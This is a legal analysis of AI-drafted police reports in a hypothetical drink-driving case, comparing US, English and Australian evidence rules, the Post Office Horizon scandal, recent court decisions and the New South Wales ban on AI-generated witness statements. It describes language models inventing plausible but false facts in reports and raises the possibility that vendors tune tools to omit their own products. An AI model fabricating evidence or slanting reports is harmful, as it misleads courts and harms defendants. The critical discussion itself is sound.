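An engineer is much harder to bring to court. Federal courts can subpoena a witness anywhere in the country, but most drink-driving cases are in state courts, whose subpoenas generally have no force outside the state. To bring in an engineer from another state, the lawyer would have to use a uniform law that every state has adopted in some form. The trial judge certifies that the witness is material, and a judge where the witness lives then decides whether the testimony is necessary and whether the journey would cause undue hardship. The second judge could easily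 refuse if the case is a first drink-driving charge.

The lawyer also has to know whom to ask for. The paper by Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues at least names some of the people who worked on the system. The lawyer could also ask for employees of the company that made the underlying model, and Stanley predicted in 2024 that a defence lawyer would one day bring OpenAI's computer scientists into a murder trial. But such employees would probably know even less about Axon's instructions.

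An Axon engineer could explain what the model had to include under those instructions. If every drink-driving report had to describe the driver's balance, the invented sentence would be much easier to explain. The engineer could also say which version of the model was running, which words the system replaces and what errors the company already knew about.

The defence could also ask about Axon's sales claims. According to Stanley, an executive told prosecutors, "We turn off all the creativity, so that it sticks to the facts." In a language model, such a setting normally controls how often the model departs from the most likely next word. Turning it down makes the output more predictable but doesn't make it true. In an account of a drink-driving arrest, the most likely next sentence may well be that the driver swayed. An engineer should be willing to concede this, but probably couldn't explain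 why the model wrote that sentence in this case.

### The maker's interest in the report

An engineer from Axon has an obvious reason to defend its product. Stanley described another interest in August 2026: Axon also sells plate readers, drones and Tasers, and has a stake in how reports portray them. His best evidence comes from Vigilant Solutions, which made automatic number-plate readers and recommended in a training slideshow that officers leave the readers out of their reports if they could. Motorola bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI report-writing product.

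Stanley compares the risk to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cheated on them, though he doubts that any company is distorting reports yet. The slideshow advised officers and did not involve a language model, so it is evidence of a motive, not of tampering. But the omission it recommended could matter a great deal. If a plate reader had alerted the officer to this car before it drifted over the centre line, a report that left this out would hide how the encounter began.

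The engineer could be more useful here than on the swaying, because whether the company's instructions mention its own products is a question with a definite answer. The lawyer should also ask for the instructions themselves, because a model can also learn from its training to favour certain descriptions, and the person who wrote the instructions might not know that it has.

### Independent experts

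The defence normally hires an expert instead of compelling one to testify. A federal court can pay for necessary expert help if the defendant can't afford it, and states have their own rules. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court required states to provide a psychiatrist for a poor defendant whose sanity would be a significant issue at trial. Courts disagree about how far that requirement extends to other experts, and a judge may be reluctant to fund a computer scientist for a misdemeanour.

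*Fensterer* shows what a good expert can add. Before the trial, Robillard told the defence's hair analyst, Peter DeForest, by telephone that he had relied on a tag of tissue at the hair's root. DeForest could therefore give the jury the explanation Robillard had forgotten and attack it. He testified that no adequate study supported the method and that hairs that fall out naturally can have the same tag.

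Nobody can have that conversation with a drafting tool. An expert could ask the model why it wrote that the driver swayed, but the reply would be newly generated text, not a recollection of producing the draft. The expert would have to test the tool from outside, for instance by giving it altered recordings. Such tests could show that the tool tends to make up signs of unsteadiness, but not whether this driver was steady. Neither the officer nor the sergeant could establish that the tool has this tendency.

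A psychologist could explain how reading a false account can alter someone's memory. The prosecutor would point out that nobody has tested this on officers reading AI drafts of their own stops, and a judge might decide that jurors already know memory is unreliable. The testimony would be most useful if the officer claims a clear memory and no footage exists to check it against.

The passenger may be a better witness than any of these people, because she was there and may have seen how the driver stood. If the defence calls her, the prosecutor will suggest that she is protecting a friend, and can ask her how much the driver drank at dinner.

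## How England and Australia handle the same problem

In England and Australia, evidence statutes, rather than a Confrontation Clause, determine when a police officer must answer questions about a written statement. Judges can also exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair. Courts in both countries accept an officer's written account more readily than American courts do, so a sentence the AI invented can get into evidence more easily.

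### Written statements in England and Wales

Suppose the officer had stopped the driver in England. Magistrates would try the case without a jury, and the officer would give his account in a written witness statement. Section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 lets the prosecution use such a statement in place of his testimony. He must sign it and declare that it is true to the best of his knowledge and belief, and the prosecution must send the defence a copy. If the defence doesn't object by a short deadline, the statement becomes evidence and he need not come to court unless the court calls him.

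This saves time when the facts aren't in dispute. But a sentence about swaying looks routine, and a driver's lawyer who hasn't watched the footage may see no reason to object to it. An American prosecutor would normally have to call the officer to testify to prove the same fact.

Under section 9, the officer can't put in writing what he could not have said if he had testified in person. The passenger's remark is still hearsay, though English judges have a broad power to admit hearsay in the interests of justice. The sentence about swaying should also be excluded if he never saw the driver sway, but someone has to object to it.

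The section requires the person who "made" the statement to sign it, but that person need not have written it. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) explains that English police often write statements for witnesses, sometimes after taking the account by telephone. The witness must read the statement or hear it read, and then adopt it by signing. Its contents must also reflect "the witness's own uninfluenced evidence". Together, these requirements are close to informed adoption, and the sentence about swaying doesn't meet them.

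If the defence objects and the officer testifies, section 139 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets him refresh his memory from the statement. American law lets a witness use almost any document for this, but the English officer must have made or verified the document when his memory was probably significantly better, and he must tell the court that it records what he remembered then. He can't honestly say that about the swaying. But he may also read his statement before he goes into court, which section 139 doesn't govern.

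If he still can't remember, section 120 of the same Act may allow the statement itself to be used as evidence that its contents are true. He would have to say that, to the best of his belief, he made the statement and it is true. The matter must also have been fresh in his memory when he made the statement. The swaying was never in his memory, but an officer who trusts his own reports may not realise that.

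### Statements made "otherwise than by a person"

Section 129 of the 2003 Act deals directly with machine output. If a representation of fact is made "otherwise than by a person" but depends for its accuracy on information a person supplied, the court can't admit it as evidence of that fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate.

If a prosecutor offered an unsigned AI draft, the section would work well for the four beers, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the passenger was right about them. Read literally, the section may not cover the swaying, because nobody at the scene supplied any information about the driver's balance. The defence could argue that people supplied it indirectly, because the model got the idea from text they had written about other drink-driving stops. The prosecution could never prove that such information was accurate for this driver.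 A court might find that argument too ingenious, but it could exclude the sentence more simply, because a sentence with no source is not evidence of how the driver stood.

Once the officer signs, the representation becomes the officer's own, and section 129 probably no longer applies. The American decisions on machine-generated statements have the same limit.

### The computer presumption and the Post Office

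English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors once had to prove that the computer was working properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. LLG (2025), an association of local-government lawyers, traces the present rule to Parliament's repeal of that section in 1999.

The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local branches, after its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. The software was faulty, and often no money was missing. Under the presumption, defendants had to produce evidence of a fault in a system they could not inspect. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect expected defendants to prove there was no loss. The Post Office had also failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults, so the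 presumption was only part of the cause. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In September 2026 the government's website still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, so the presumption seems to be unchanged.

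The presumption that a computer was working properly would do little to prove that the driver swayed, because a language model can add a plausible but false sentence while working normally. The presumption matters more for the audit log. If the log shows that the officer opened the footage before he signed, a defence that disputes the log would first have to find some evidence of a fault. As with Horizon, the police or the vendor would hold most of that evidence.

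### How English police use language models

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, list 15 police tasks that language models could do within five years, and say that many are already being piloted. The tasks include turning an interview transcript into a chronological witness statement, and drafting the case summary that forms the basis of the prosecution if the defendant pleads guilty. Another is checking whether a statement covers every legal element of the offence. This could remind an officer to ask the witness another question. But if the software flagged that the officer's own statement lacked evidence that a driver was impaired, he might be tempted to add details he didn't actually remember.

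Hertfordshire police tested a tool called ADA, which drafted witness statements from interviews. One draft described a woman as being of "average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described her. The force also had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement that officers produced with the tool, which made more work for its disclosure officers and prosecutors.

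This extra work helps the defence. English prosecutors must list relevant material they hold but don't plan to use, and a statutory code requires investigators to keep draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. The officer in the hypothetical case added a sentence to the AI draft, so the draft differs from the final statement. Calder and colleagues think a draft containing invented evidence belongs on the list even if someone corrected it, though they note there is no consensus yet on how to treat such drafts. They also warn that the defence could use the invented text to suggest the witness had changed their account, which would be unfair to a witness who never said it.

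They describe a further difficulty in magistrates' courts, where over 90 per cent of criminal cases end. Magistrates decide both whether evidence is admissible and whether the defendant is guilty, so even if they exclude the sentence about swaying, they will already have read it.

Some officers have also used general chatbots. West Midlands Police gave inaccurate intelligence about a football match to officials who were deciding whether to ban visiting Israeli fans. Its chief constable later wrote that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, and that the force had thought it came from a Google search. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes a misconduct investigation of a senior Derbyshire detective, whose alleged use of Copilot went beyond drafting to making decisions.

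By June 2026, police in England and Wales had paused the use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). Thorne (2026) writes in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that the pause covers only some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work.

### What the English courts have decided

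The Court of Appeal has decided two cases about AI and witnesses' accounts, and neither involved a tool like Draft One.

In *R v Jerome Gibson* (2026), a police officer uploaded a victim's interview to Copilot and asked for the "most impactful" statement possible for the sentencing hearing. He told it to aim for the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Dolan and Hill report that the court called this "deplorable" and said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement of any kind "in this way". But it held that the statement had not increased the offender's 44-month sentence, so this ground of his appeal failed. The sentencing judge had recognised the rhetoric and relied only on a few facts that the victim had given in the interview, such as the offender's balaclava.

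A court could read "in this way" to mean any use of AI to write a statement. Dolan and Hill read it more narrowly. They think the court objected to the officer's corruption of the evidence and that AI was merely the means. On that reading, *Gibson* doesn't clearly cover an officer who has AI draft a statement and carelessly signs it.

In *R v FGD* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered a rape trial in which the complainant had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. A search of the complainant's phone found a summary of the night in question and 24 likely questions with suggested answers. The trial judge stopped the case because he thought a fair trial was impossible. The Court of Appeal agreed that coaching a witness is forbidden, whether by a person or an AI, but reversed his decision. The complainant appeared to have given a recorded interview to police years before using AI, so AI had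 not affected the main evidence. The jury could also read the AI's advice, whereas human coaching usually happens in private and leaves no record.

In both cases, the court could compare the AI text with an earlier account that AI had not influenced. The officer in the invented case has no such account, because he wrote nothing down before he read the AI draft. If his force also failed to keep the draft, he would lack the second safeguard in *FGD*. The court invited police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules to consider regulating AI. An obvious first rule would require officers to record what they remember before any software drafts a statement.

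### Australian officers who read their statements aloud

Most Australian witnesses need the court's permission to refresh their memory from a document while testifying. In deciding, the court considers whether the witness wrote the document, or found it accurate, while the events were fresh in their memory. Police officers, however, can give evidence for the prosecution by reading out a written statement they made earlier, under section 33 of the uniform Evidence Acts. These Acts apply in federal courts, New South Wales, Victoria and several other jurisdictions.

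The officer must have made the statement at the time of the events or soon afterwards, and signed it when he made it. The defence must receive a copy a reasonable time before he testifies. Draft One would make the first two conditions easier to meet because it works quickly. The section doesn't require him to have forgotten the events or to say that he remembers them.

Authorship therefore matters more in Australia than in the United States, because the words in the statement become the testimony. When the officer reads out "The driver swayed as he stood beside the car", the court hears it as an eyewitness account. In an American court, he would have to testify from memory or satisfy the rule on recorded recollection. The Australian defence lawyer can still cross-examine the officer, but by then he has read the sentence aloud, and it is too late to find out what he remembers without help.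 The lawyer should ask the magistrate to have him describe the driver's balance from memory before he reads the statement.

The lawyer could also argue that section 33 doesn't apply, because it covers only a statement "made by the police officer", and software made this one. The argument is reasonable for the sentence about swaying, but a court may well decide that a person makes a statement by signing it, as with an affidavit drafted by a lawyer. It would be harder to get the sentence excluded as unreliable. Judges must exclude prosecution evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice outweighs its value, but the High Court held in *IMM v The Queen* (2016) that a judge assessing that value should assume the jury will accept the evidence.

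### The New South Wales ban

New South Wales has gone further than England and told witnesses not to use generative AI for their statements at all. *Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025), issued by Chief Justice Andrew Bell, forbids using it to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements and other material meant to reflect a witness's evidence, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase that evidence. Each statement must include a declaration that generative AI was not used for these purposes.

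The note requires a statement to reflect the witness's own knowledge, and warns that AI can produce plausible but inaccurate or fictitious text. *‘Not a substitute’: Chief Justice responds to criticisms of GenAI ban* (Neilson, 2024) reports that Bell also wanted to keep "laziness" out of the legal profession. The Law Society of NSW's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice* gives the reason that best fits police work, the risk that AI will contaminate witness statements with material that isn't properly in evidence.

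The ban covers criminal cases, as it applies to "all proceedings" in the Supreme Court, though lawyers are expressly allowed to use AI to draft Crown Case Statements, which set out the prosecution's case. The state's District Court adopted the ban from February 2025. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) extended it to the Local Court from 12 January 2026, which matters most here because that court hears ordinary drink-driving cases.

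The note doesn't mention police, and some of its warnings are only for lawyers and people without lawyers. But the ban on AI-generated witness statements has no exception for officers, so it seems to cover any statement that an officer reads out under section 33. It is less clear whether the ban covers the summary of facts that a court often receives after a guilty plea. The ban includes "other material tendered in evidence", but a prosecutor could argue that the summary is more like a Crown Case Statement. If that is right, the sentencing magistrate could still be told about the swaying.

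The note allows transcription as long as the software doesn't generate substantive content. An officer could therefore use the transcript of his body-camera audio but not the narrative that Draft One writes from it. He might argue that the AI draft counts as preparation, which the note also permits, but that argument would be weak if he signed most of the draft's sentences unchanged.

The ban is stricter than the rules for human drafters, because a solicitor may still draft a witness's affidavit. *Proctor*, the Queensland Law Society's magazine, warns that even using a chatbot to tidy a witness's account may produce a document that is no longer the witness's own. Its article *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) advises lawyers to keep the first draft so they can show that the software added nothing.

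### Drafting tools in Australian police forces

Australian police have tested Draft One, but there is little public evidence that they use it routinely. Fradella and White report that the test that produced a false threat was limited to a past case. Sainsbury (2026), in *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail*, puts law enforcement spending on Axon's Tasers, cameras and cloud storage at $400 million and expects AI report-writing to come next. Forces that already store their recordings with Axon could easily add it.

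Other uses are further from sworn evidence. AI Atlas' *AI use in Australian criminal proceedings* describes a system that summarises crime reports the public submits online. A person handles each summary before it goes to frontline officers. The Australian Federal Police makes limited use of a language model, mainly to process large amounts of data, and requires a person to review the output, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026). The force withholds detailed examples, so its statement doesn't show whether officers use the model for witness statements.

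### A ban, a disclosure or a signature

If the officer had obeyed the New South Wales ban, the swaying would probably have stayed out of the report. He didn't remember any swaying, so he would have had little reason to mention it, unless he used it as a stock phrase. He would have had to describe the smell of alcohol in his own words, even though the tool's version was accurate. He could have reported the passenger's remark from the transcript and said that he didn't remember hearing it. The report would have taken him somewhat longer to write and might have left out some useful details.

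If he ignored the ban, he would have to declare falsely that he had not used generative AI. This is an underrated advantage of the rule, because an officer can sign a false sentence about swaying without noticing it, but he can't easily overlook having used a drafting tool when he faces punishment for lying about it. He would be hard to catch, though, since experienced supervisors can't recognise AI-assisted reports. The practice note sets no penalty of its own, but Neilson reported that lawyers who broke it could face contempt proceedings and lose the evidence. A court that excluded the whole statement would also lose what the officer saw of the driver's eyes and typed himself.

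Mandatory disclosure, the approach in California and Utah, would leave all four sentences in the report. The driver's lawyer would learn that AI was involved and could ask for the AI draft, which only California requires departments to keep. Dolan and Hill suggest a simple version for England, in which the declaration of truth would also say whether the witness had used AI. Under section 9, that could prompt a lawyer to object before the deadline. But the lawyer still would not know to ask about the sentence on swaying, and if every officer used the same tool, lawyers might soon stop noticing the disclosure.

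Relying on the signature would make the officer answerable for all four sentences and leave the driver to find the false one. England mostly takes this approach when officers use AI despite the pause, but its rules on keeping drafts reduce the risk of relying on the signature. An English lawyer who obtained the AI draft would see the swaying in it and could insist that the officer come to court. In New South Wales, an officer who wrongly declared that he had not used AI could read the same sentence aloud, and the lawyer might not know that a draft existed.
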